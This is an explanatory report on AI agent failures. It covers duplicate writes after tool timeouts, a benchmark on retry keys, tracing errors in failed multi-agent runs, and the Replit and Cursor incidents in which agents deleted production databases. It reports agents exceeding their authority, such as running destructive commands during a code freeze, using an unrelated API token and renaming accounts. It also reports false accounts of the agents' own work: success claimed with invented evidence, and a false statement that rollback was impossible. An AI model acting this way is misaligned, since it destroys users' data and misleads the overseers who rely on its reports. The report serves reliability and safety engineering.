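| Factor | Faults that a check can resolve | Faults that it can't |
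|---|---|---|
| Model | 53 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Tool contract | 30 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Type of fault | 18 per cent | 10 per cent |

These are shares of the explained variation between runs, not shares of the duplicates. They also depend on what Li chose to compare, because a factor that hardly varies can't explain much. If every service had accepted keys, the contract's share would have been far smaller. Li split the faults into these two groups only after registering the study plan. In the registered analysis, which combined the groups, the model's share was 9 per cent and the contract's was 36 per cent.

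A separate comparison of the four harnesses put the harness's share at 3 per cent for faults that a check can resolve and 0 per cent for the others. Li gave all the harnesses the same introductory instructions and tools, which removed some of their usual differences. The result is good evidence that these three products handle timeouts alike, but weaker evidence that a harness can't make a difference. Two of Li's other experiments show that it can.

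In one LIMBO test, the harness repeated failed calls up to three times before showing the model an error, as many software libraries do by default. The share of runs in which every action took effect exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent. *UndoBench* (2026) reports a similar result for simple automatic retries: in five workflows without keys or other protection against duplicates, all 400 retries after a lost acknowledgement created a duplicate. A database migration in the same benchmark produced none because the database rejected a second entry with the same identity.

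Automatic retries also weaken human approval. After a person approves a single £50 payment, a lower-level library may send the request three more times without another approval prompt.

In the other experiment, Li put a software guard between the agent and the services. The guard attaches keys where services accept them, checks whether an action took effect before letting an identical call through, and blocks repeats that it can't check. It raised exactly-once success for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59 to 76 per cent. But for GPT-6-sol, duplicates rose from 50 to 71 per cent when a request was still in progress, which the guard's check couldn't detect. The guard had told the model it would check before any retry, and the model then asked the operator in only 3 per cent of runs, down from 12. Li recommends that such software attach keys silently and not promise a check that can't determine whether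 the original request will take effect.

### Reports of success

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. In 90 per cent of these, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80 per cent it also listed no operation as uncertain. A supervisor reading only these reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge or email.

Most of these reports were probably mistakes rather than attempts to deceive. In the LinkedIn run, the agent had checked the posts twice and found nothing wrong. But it had received a timeout on one of its calls, and the report had a field for that kind of doubt. A harness could fill in this field by recording every write that returned a timeout, whether or not the agent mentions it.

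The agents were no more careful with actions they couldn't undo. After an ambiguous error, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6 per cent of runs, and reversible writes in 6.3 per cent. The difference could be due to chance.

### Why checking can't be enough

Li proves two propositions about recovery after a timeout. The first concerns a write that isn't idempotent, doesn't accept a key, and times out at time *t*₀. Li compares the case where the service never executes the request with the case where it executes the request after a further delay *δ*. Let *λ* be the time a completed action takes to appear in the service's lists.

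The proposition covers any policy that chooses the agent's next step only from what the agent has observed. If the policy always completes the task within time *T* when the first request never executes, it creates a duplicate in the other world whenever *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*. The proof has three steps:

1. If the first request never executes, the agent can complete the task only by sending another. The policy always completes it, so the agent sends the second request by *t*₀ + *T* at the latest.
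2. If the first request is merely slow, every check before *t*₀ + *δ* + *λ* also finds nothing. The agent has observed exactly the same things as in the first world, so it sends the second request here too.
3. The slow request then takes effect as well, and the action has happened twice.

For example, an agent that always retries within ten minutes will create a duplicate if the first request takes long enough. More checks don't help, because they all return the same empty result. The condition on *δ* is slightly stricter than the proof needs, since any delay longer than *T* is enough.

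Without a key, the agent has two options. If the service guarantees that every request finishes or fails within a time *Δ*, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ*, check once and then act safely. Li notes that few services document such a limit. Otherwise, the agent can give up on always finishing by itself, and either leave the write undone or ask a person who can see internal service records that the agent's tools don't provide.

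The second proposition is that keys solve the problem if the service executes each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent then only has to keep sending the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it. Every copy of the request carries that key, including a slow original and any network duplicates, so at most one takes effect. At least one does because the agent doesn't stop before the acknowledgement.

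This proof depends on the service storing the key. A service that deletes keys after 24 hours will treat a later retry as a new request. Long tasks can exceed that limit, for example if they pause over a weekend while somebody approves the next step. The agent also has to keep the key, and a summary of its context can omit a key as easily as a basket identifier.

### Waiting or sending a key

Li measured how well waiting works as a substitute. Software intercepted the second request, waited until a set time after the first, then looked for any trace of the first and sent the second only if it found none. The table gives the share of runs in which every action took effect exactly once, and the average simulated length of a run. The slow request always took 90 seconds in the first pair of columns, and took between 40 seconds and two hours in the second pair.

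| Remedy | 90 seconds: exactly once | Length | 40 seconds to 2 hours: exactly once | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 per cent | 2.9 min | 34 per cent | 2.8 min |
| Waiting 1 minute | 43 per cent | 3.2 min | 42 per cent | 2.9 min |
| Waiting 2 minutes | 99 per cent | 3.8 min | not tested | not tested |
| Waiting 5 minutes | 99 per cent | 6.2 min | 67 per cent | 6.1 min |
| Waiting 1 hour | not tested | not tested | 84 per cent | 49.9 min |
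| Keys on every write | 91 per cent | 0.9 min | 92 per cent | 0.9 min |
| Keys on every write, with guard | 93 per cent | 1.5 min | 94 per cent | 1.5 min |

Waiting two minutes worked better than keys when the delay was always 90 seconds, so waiting is a good remedy where a service documents a short limit on delays. With unpredictable delays, even an hour's wait was too short in 18 per cent of cases, and the average run took 50 minutes. The exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose to simulate, but if delays have no limit, any fixed wait will be too short for some requests.

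When Li let every write accept a key and changed nothing else, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. It fell from 61 to 9 per cent for requests still in progress and from 74 to 7 per cent for requests delivered twice. The agents attached keys in 98 per cent of the faulty runs.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that used keys wrongly. In the tests with slow requests, agents reused the original key for 432 second attempts, and none created a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first request had no key, and 68 per cent led to a duplicate, because a key on the second request can't identify the first. In two cases the agent invented a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both created a duplicate. A harness could prevent these duplicates by choosing one key for each intended action and using it for every attempt, whatever key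 the model supplies.

### How far LIMBO's figures reach

LIMBO's rates apply only after a fault has occurred, and the experiment doesn't show how often real services time out, which largely determines the risk on a long task. Suppose an agent makes 100 writes, each write has a 1 per cent chance of timing out while still in progress, and 56 per cent of these timeouts lead to a duplicate. The chance of at least one duplicate is then 1 − (1 − 0.0056)¹⁰⁰, or about 43 per cent. If the chance of such a timeout is 0.1 per cent per write, the chance of at least one duplicate falls to about 5 per cent.

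The services were simulated, though Li modelled them on the documented behaviour of real ones. The experiment used only twelve task templates, so the rates for individual models are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's 68 per cent for slow requests, for example, has a margin of error of about 15 points. The tasks were also far too short to fill an agent's context. The operator, when available, always answered truthfully.

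The figures may be too favourable because every instruction ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which few real users would add. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 per cent for faults that a check can resolve, and from 58 to 71 per cent for slow requests. Most of the first increase came from the weaker models. The sentence made practically no difference for requests delivered twice, since the models couldn't do anything about these.

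### What MCP leaves out

LIMBO's services received their keys as ordinary tool arguments, which the developer of any MCP server can add today. But MCP has no standard field for keys, so a harness can't attach them to every tool in the same way. MCP's existing hint that a tool is idempotent doesn't replace a key. In March, *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a draft change to MCP's Python library, proposed an `idempotencyKey` field so that clients could retry safely after a timeout. The reviewer closed the draft because the library can't add fields before the specification does. The maintainers had left keys to a future proposal, which nobody had yet filed. The July revision's list of changes doesn't include such a field.

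That revision also made resending part of normal operation, because a client answers a server's question by sending the original call again. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that the server's developer has to make sure the second call doesn't repeat the work. A server that charges a card before it asks for confirmation could charge it twice.

MCP's error messages rarely help a client decide whether to retry. The full results of Mehan's audit of 21 failed calls cover six things that a program might need to know. The first column of figures uses only the machine-readable fields, and the second also uses the text:

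| Information about the failure | Fields alone | Fields and text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 | 21 |
| What kind of response makes sense, such as logging in or correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What needs fixing, such as a particular argument | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| When and whether it is safe to send the same request again | 0 | 0 |

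All eight replies that indicated a kind of response had the same error code. Five were about a tool that didn't exist and three were about a wrong argument, so a program couldn't identify the cause from the code.

For the audit, Mehan drew 54 repositories at random from MCP's public registry, but only 15 listed a remote server, and only ten of those servers could be included. Because the sample contains no timeouts, the zero in the last row is little evidence of how servers describe timeouts. One person classified all the replies, and the servers used 2025 versions of MCP.

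A standard field for retry information would be easy to define. HTTP already has one for how long a client should wait before trying again, and Mehan built a small client that reads recovery instructions from a separate part of the error. The client chose the intended response in all 21 cases, but only because Mehan had added the right instructions to the errors. A server could also be wrong about whether a retry is safe, so a client would have to decide which servers to trust, as it does with hints.

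### One key too many

Even when a service offers keys and the prompt explains how they work, a model may use the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a single decision after a timeout. In one task, the agent had tried to open an issue in a code repository, the call had timed out, and a check had not found the issue. The prompt included the original key and explained that the check might be out of date and that only that key prevents a duplicate. The correct choice was to retry with the original key.

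Some prompts contained one more line, which mentioned a second key that offered no protection. This could happen in practice if the key of another operation appeared in a log that the agent had read. The wording of this line strongly affected GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Description of the second key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the wrong key | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
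| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

Three more variants of each description gave similar results. Luna retried with the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the other key was described as a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the description was neutral. Luna's mistake is understandable, since the phrase "recovery key" suggests that purpose, but it contradicted the rules stated in the same prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

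Counting duplicates isn't enough, as the last row of the table shows. Luna created none with the "unrelated" description, but it left the task unresolved in 18 of 40 decisions when a safe retry was available. Liu and colleagues therefore score whether a retry was justified separately from what it caused. They count a retry as justified if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. An unjustified retry can still turn out well if the first attempt happened to fail.

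Liu and colleagues also found that, in prompts without a key, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. These prompts barely explained how reliable the check was, and the researchers don't claim that either behaviour is better.

RetryBench used only four invented software tasks, phrases chosen by the researchers, and models with reasoning switched off. The finding about wording comes from a single model, which OpenAI may change without renaming it. Single decisions are also a poor guide to how a model behaves over a whole run. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions, yet a model of the same name created duplicates in 65 per cent of LIMBO runs with slow requests. The tasks and settings differed, but an agent that can continue after a cautious decision also has more chances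 to make a mistake.

### Blocking unsafe retries

A harness can block unjustified retries, but then the agent may leave legitimate work undone. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with software that tracks every state a service could be in, given what the agent has observed. The software blocks an action if it would break the rules in any of those states, however unlikely. For instance, if a check finds nothing, it still blocks a second request without a key while the first could take effect.

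Two models worked behind this filter on 58 pairs of simulated recovery tasks. Given only the evidence, they reached a completion that the software could certify as safe in 9 of the 58 cases. When the software also recommended the next step, they did so in 30 of the 58. They also proposed fewer actions, 272 instead of 399. The filter prevented new violations in both conditions, so the advice helped by getting more work done.

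Zhu and colleagues gave the software a complete list of how each service might behave, including how long a request might take. Real services seldom provide that much information. The advice may not require elaborate planning, since three simpler strategies completed as many tasks as the planner, 28 of 37, in a separate test without language models. Some tasks can't be completed safely because no available evidence can distinguish a slow request from a failed one. The software hands these tasks to a person or reports the outcome as unknown.

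## Where errors begin and who notices them: 95 failed runs

Instead of looking for a colleague named Alex Turner, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", and it had chances to notice this mistake. Wang and colleagues report that the change left two people called Alex Turner in the company directory. The agent then guessed addresses for the code repository and the company wiki and searched the web twice, but none of this worked. Finally, it opened a direct message to Mike Chen, began it with "Hi Alex" and waited 81 turns for a reply.

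The agent could see both the duplicate name and the wrong recipient, but it reacted to neither. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), the benchmark the task comes from, describes the agent as renaming another user, but according to the log, the agent renamed itself.

A fault is a possible cause of trouble, here the decision to alter the directory instead of searching it. An error is a deviation in the state of the agent or its surroundings, such as the duplicate name or the belief that Alex had received the question. A failure is a breach of what the task required, and here the agent never copied the repository or started the server. An agent can correct an error before it leads to a failure. A run can reach its goal and still fail in another respect. Even if this agent had found the repository, renaming accounts would have been a failure because the task gave it no authority to do so.

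### Tracing a failure to its origin

For their own study, published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues traced 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Eighty-eight came from Who&When, a collection that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents, such as a web surfer and a coder, produced 29 of these. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a new team for each question, produced the other 59. The remaining seven came from MAD, a smaller collection of logs from several systems.

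A separate instance of the model Claude read each log in full and filled in a 38-field form. It had to find the earliest fault that led to the failure and trace its consequences to the final answer. It also recorded whether anything in the log contradicted the fault, whether anyone noticed it, and which checks could have caught it.

| Kind of fault at the origin | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42 per cent |
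| Invented fact, result or argument | 25 | 26 per cent |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 | 11 per cent |
| Faulty coordination between agents | 8 | 8 per cent |
| Faulty tool or interface | 7 | 7 per cent |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4 per cent |
| Outside system | 1 | 1 per cent |

One agent passed the placeholder `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool as if it were a real key, and the tool reported success. In some CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled version of the question, so the agents worked on the wrong problem from the start.

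In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later. The 18 per cent figure is less early than it sounds, because the CaptainAgent runs had a median length of only nine steps, which puts the error at the second step. The instructions were also to identify the earliest relevant fault, which favours early answers.

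### How far to trust the annotation

People did not systematically check the annotations, but Who&When has human labels for comparison. Zhang and colleagues call an agent's mistake at a given step decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts labelled the decisive errors from the logs. They needed about 84 hours in total and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

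Claude picked the same step as the experts in 40 of 88 runs and came within one step in 52 (59 per cent). This is a moderate result, since a random guess in a nine-step run would come that close about 30 per cent of the time. In 37 runs Claude placed the origin earlier than the experts did, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. In 11 runs it placed the origin later. Wang and colleagues checked these 11 by hand and found that in most, the agents had repaired the error the experts labelled and a different fault had led to the failure.

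Models are generally poor at finding the first mistake in a failed run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on runs that people had already labelled. The best model found the exact step in 26.8 per cent of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3 per cent of failed computer-use runs. The origin given for any single error in the 95-run study is therefore uncertain, and the overall pattern needs support from other evidence.

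### The same pattern in coding agents

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of that support. It covers 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, using seven models and three harnesses. Claude drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label. Unlike the 95-run study, it includes 610 successful runs as well as 1,184 failed ones.

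The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7, about a quarter of the way through. The point after which the agent never recovered typically came at around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent took the empty output for success and built an entire website in the wrong folder. At step 23, the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

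Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9 per cent of decisive errors to poor use of information the agent already had or could have checked. Unverified assumptions, like the one about the folder, are the largest group, at 30.7 per cent of all decisive errors. A lack of knowledge or skill accounts for 32.8 per cent. The pattern was similar in the 95 runs, where wrong decisions despite adequate information were most common.

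Early errors aren't always the main problem, though. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Problems with correcting errors and reaching agreement were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many arose after the agents had seen one another's answers.

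### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error was introduced. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 60 runs (88 per cent of the 68), an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of those runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

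A sample of failures can't show whether successful agents receive more evidence of errors or use it better. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of successful and failed runs suggests that they use it better. Signs of an error appeared in 74 per cent of successful runs and 72 per cent of failed ones. When signs appeared, the agent responded to at least one in 92 per cent of successful runs and 37 per cent of failed ones. The real gap may be smaller, because they counted only responses made before recovery became impossible, and failed runs often passed that point before the first sign appeared.

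An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs (31 per cent). The system responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt, but no response fully removed the error. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that its agents were stuck in a loop. It then changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

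The sample contains no successful repairs partly because it includes only failed runs, and a run in which the agent repairs its error is likely to succeed. Of Zhao and colleagues' successful runs, 71 per cent recovered from at least one error, in a median of five steps.

Failed coding agents rarely stopped once they could no longer recover. The table shows their main behaviour after that point and its share of the wasted steps.

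| Behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Running checks that can't change the outcome | 28 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Giving up quickly | 18 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Repeating the same approach | 15 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Claiming success with invented evidence | 15 per cent | 13 per cent |

Agents invented evidence of success in 26 per cent of failed runs, including runs in which this wasn't the main behaviour. In 84 per cent of these cases, they started inventing it at or after the point of no return. Most false reports in LIMBO came from agents that hadn't noticed a duplicate, whereas these agents made up evidence for results they didn't have.

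### How an error spreads

Rahman and colleagues labelled individual steps as right or wrong, which lets us measure how often one error follows another. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Hard tasks may explain part of the difference, since they produce more wrong steps throughout.

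If each step's correctness depended only on the step before it, a series of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. The damage lasts much longer because an agent can take sensible steps from a false starting point, as with the website in the wrong folder. In 84.1 per cent of failed runs in these two fields, the last step looked correct by itself, so a supervisor who checked only the end of the log would have found nothing wrong.

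Wang and colleagues use a simple model, with probabilities invented for illustration, to show why repair matters so much. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 per cent chance of failing for good. Without repair, about one run in ten avoids failure over 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25 per cent chance per step of becoming clean again, about six in ten avoid failure.

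Noticing an error isn't enough to repair it. After a first mistake, Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering agents missed the error in their own reasoning in 76 per cent of cases, yet they solved the task 72 per cent of the time because failing tests showed them what to fix. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks, because their environments gave them less useful feedback. Rahman and colleagues treat these contrasts as provisional because the samples are small.

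### Which checks would have reached the errors

For each of the 95 runs, the annotator listed every kind of check that could have observed the error and acted on the affected state, then chose the most direct one.

| Check | Could have reached the error | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads unused evidence | 70 runs (74 per cent) | 11 runs |
| Task conditions fixed at the start | 64 runs (67 per cent) | 17 runs |
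| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 runs (43 per cent) | 17 runs |
| Rules for stopping stalls and loops | 38 runs (40 per cent) | 14 runs |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 runs (38 per cent) | 20 runs |
| Human review | 31 runs (33 per cent) | 0 |
| Rules for individual tool calls | 30 runs (32 per cent) | 3 runs |
| Tests | 20 runs (21 per cent) | 8 runs |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 runs (19 per cent) | 4 runs |
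| Separating data from instructions | 4 runs (4 per cent) | 1 run |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 run (1 per cent) | 0 |

Fixing the task's conditions at the start means writing down the required result, the limits and the agent's authority, so that they stay the same when the plan changes. In the Alex Turner run, such conditions could have ruled out changes to the user directory. Wang and colleagues also suggest checking that the name in a message matches its recipient, and bringing in a person after a set number of identical waiting turns.

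These figures are judgements about logs. Nobody reran the agents with the checks in place, and a judge given the evidence may overlook it just as the agent did. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs and predict whether each had passed the point of no return. Its warnings were right 82 per cent of the time, but it caught only 18.2 per cent of the cases when given only the task's name. With the task's requirements it caught 28.8 per cent, and for errors that involved ignoring a requirement, the share it caught rose from 3 to 22 per cent. This supports setting the conditions in advance and giving them to the judge, though the model's warnings rarely came in time to prevent a failure.

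Training a model specifically to find errors may help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on human-labelled runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the frontier models. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. Choosing among attempts works only where the rejected ones have no lasting effects, as in a sandbox.

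### Why going back is rarely enough

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so a run can return to an earlier state after an error. According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the other four, the error had already reached the agents' shared state.

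Checkpoints are credited with only one run in the table because a checkpoint doesn't detect anything. The figure of 35 holds only if something else has noticed the error and identified a safe point to return to. It also favours checkpoints because none of the 95 runs changed a shared or outside system. In the Alex Turner run, restoring the agent's state would have left the renamed account in the directory.

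### What failure labels leave out

Developers often sort failures with a taxonomy, a fixed list of failure types. MAST, a widely used taxonomy for multi-agent systems, has 14 types. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises MAST's three main groups as specification issues, misalignment between agents and verification failures.

Such labels can help separate failed runs from successful ones. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), the label "incorrect verification" applied to 66 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14 per cent of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent, so the label alone doesn't show that a run failed.

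The label also doesn't identify the cause. Wang and colleagues applied it to 44 of their runs, where the errors had begun in five different ways. In 16 an agent had made a wrong decision, in another 16 it had invented something, and in six the agents had passed on the task incorrectly. A verifier would have needed to check the source of a claim in one run and the original question in another.

Counting the most frequent mistakes can be similarly misleading. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, faulty actions such as invalid commands made up 45.1 per cent of all mistakes, but only 35 per cent of these were new, and the rest followed from earlier mistakes. Among reasoning errors, 69 per cent were new. Distinctions between narrower types of mistake are less reliable, because the two models that classified the mistakes often disagreed about the exact type.

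### An answer that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found Magentic-One runs in which the orchestrator asked its model for a progress report, the model provider's content filter rejected the request, and the run stopped with an error. The harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

A text search of all 184 Who&When logs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45 per cent), and 25 of those runs ended with such an answer. None of the 126 CaptainAgent runs did. This is the study's firmest result because it doesn't depend on Claude's annotations.

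The human labels in Who&When attribute four of the 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to another agent, mostly the web surfer. The labels may correctly identify an earlier mistake, but the crash also left the agents no chance to recover from it. A developer who relied on the labels might spend weeks improving the web surfer and still get the same crashes. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also assigns failures by agent, with about half attributed to agents that act on the environment and 18 to 29 per cent to orchestrators or planners. These shares help developers improve agents only if the benchmark counts harness failures separately.

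Other studies can miss these failures by excluding them. Of a possible 5,040 runs, Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 that ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure and harness problems. That is reasonable for a study of agents' decisions, but users still experience those runs as failures. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting them separately. A harness could also return an explicit error instead of an invented answer, so the user knows the work is unfinished.

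### Damage in runs that pass

The 95 runs mostly involve research questions and programming in sandboxes, and many of the systems are old. The CaptainAgent teams used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues' agents used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are also well behind the best models of late 2026. The exact rates probably don't carry over to current agents, and the runs contain no evidence about lasting damage to outside systems.

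Rahman and colleagues looked for such damage in all their runs, including those that passed their tests. They found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary for the task, and 75 per cent were irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. A keyword search for dangerous commands missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions, so finding them required reading the whole log.

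## Credentials wider than the task: two deleted production databases

The agent that deleted a folder to free disk space was working in a sandbox, but coding agents have also deleted companies' live data in everyday use, with no attacker involved. In July 2025 Replit's agent emptied a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database, the one that real users depend on. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Both companies got their data back after it had seemed lost for good.

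### Replit: one database for tests and live records

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was building an app on Replit by describing to the agent what he wanted. He had declared a code freeze, and the agent had instructions in a project file to change nothing without his explicit permission. As heise's *Artificial intelligence* explains, Replit used the same database for previews, tests and production at the time, so the agent could reach the live records with its ordinary development access.

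Lemkin's posts and screenshots, many of them collected in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), give this sequence:

1. By 18 July, the agent's queries were returning nothing, and the database appeared empty.
2. The agent ran `npm run db:push` without asking. This command usually changes a database's structure to match the code.
3. Lemkin found that the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies had gone.
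4. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible.
5. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

In a post of 20 July reproduced by SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. The cause is less certain. The agent wrote that it "panicked" on seeing an empty database, but if the database was already empty, something had removed the data before the command ran. The agent's explanation may also be unreliable, because a model composes such explanations afterwards and this agent had been wrong about the rollback.

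Accounts of the damage differ too. SaaStr describes the records as live business data, while heise reports that Lemkin called the app a demo with real data in it. Heise also says he lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives that figure as the time he had spent building before the deletion. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) says Lemkin recovered the data manually, whereas Lemkin credited the rollback. It is also unclear what his eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr connects them with the code freeze, but The Register quotes him on them right after describing 4,000 fictional people whom the agent had added to a database.

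Replit had already offered a way to recover the database for two months. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes how Replit saved the database's state with every checkpoint and could typically restore it to any moment in the past seven days. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation of this feature. The agent's false statement was dangerous in itself, because a user who believed it might not have tried the rollback before the history expired.

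Replit then began separating development and production databases, and it now gives each published app its own production database. It also announced a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin welcomed the changes but said users still had no way to enforce a code freeze.

### PocketOS: a token made for domain names

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his account on X as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a login that didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

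To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string that gives whoever sends it access to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deleting volumes. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The newest backup he could reach was three months old, so on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day reconstructing bookings from payments, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data.

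The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane's post places it one day after Railway's 23 April announcement, and AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry has the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies Saturday 25 April, the day Crane published the post.

Railway published its account on 28 April, four days after the deletion, in a blog post by Abdelwahab titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, gave ABC News a statement the next day.

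| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Why could the token delete a volume? | Railway had no tokens with narrower rights | This token covered the whole account, but narrower ones existed |
| What happened to the backups? | Railway kept them in the volume, so they disappeared with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway had further copies off-site |
| Why was there no delay? | The API demanded no confirmation | The agent used a legacy endpoint that lacked the usual delay |
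| How quickly did Railway respond? | It had no answer after 30 hours | It restored the data 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane made contact |

The last two answers are compatible, and Crane later confirmed the 30 minutes. Each side is partly right about tokens. Railway did offer tokens for a single workspace or project, though Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. But these tokens don't limit what a program can do where they apply, and Crane needed one that could only change domains. PocketOS's domains probably belonged to its production environment, and if so, a token restricted to that environment could still have deleted the volume in it.

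The risk was already public, and at least one customer had run into it before PocketOS did, although the term "legacy endpoint" makes the missing delay sound like an oversight. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after a similar deletion on 13 April. An employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

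### Three causes and what removing each would have done

Each incident combined a bad decision by the model, access that permitted the deletion, and a service that carried it out at once.

| Change | SaaStr | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows its instructions | No deletion | No deletion |
| The agent's access doesn't extend to production data | The agent can damage only test data | No deletion, unless the agent finds another token |
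| The service delays deletion and protects backups | The database still goes down, but a rollback is available, as it was in fact | The database still goes down, but Crane can restore it within minutes |

Any one of these changes would have prevented PocketOS's weekend without data, but some are more dependable than others. Relying on the model to behave better works only if it does so in every run. Suppose one job in 10,000 leads an agent to delete something without permission, and a company runs 100 jobs a week. The chance of at least one such deletion in a year is 1 − 0.9999⁵²⁰⁰, or about 41 per cent. Restricting the token has to be done only once, and the restriction applies to every later run that uses the token, including runs with a different model.

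Delayed deletion helps even when nobody foresaw the mistake. It also protects against errors by a tired employee or a faulty script. But it only limits the damage, and PocketOS would still have had an outage.

### Instructions and permissions

Both agents had instructions that should have stopped them. The rule Cursor's agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive git commands, such as overwriting shared code history, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is far worse, but it isn't a git command, so the agent had to infer from the rule's purpose that this was forbidden too.

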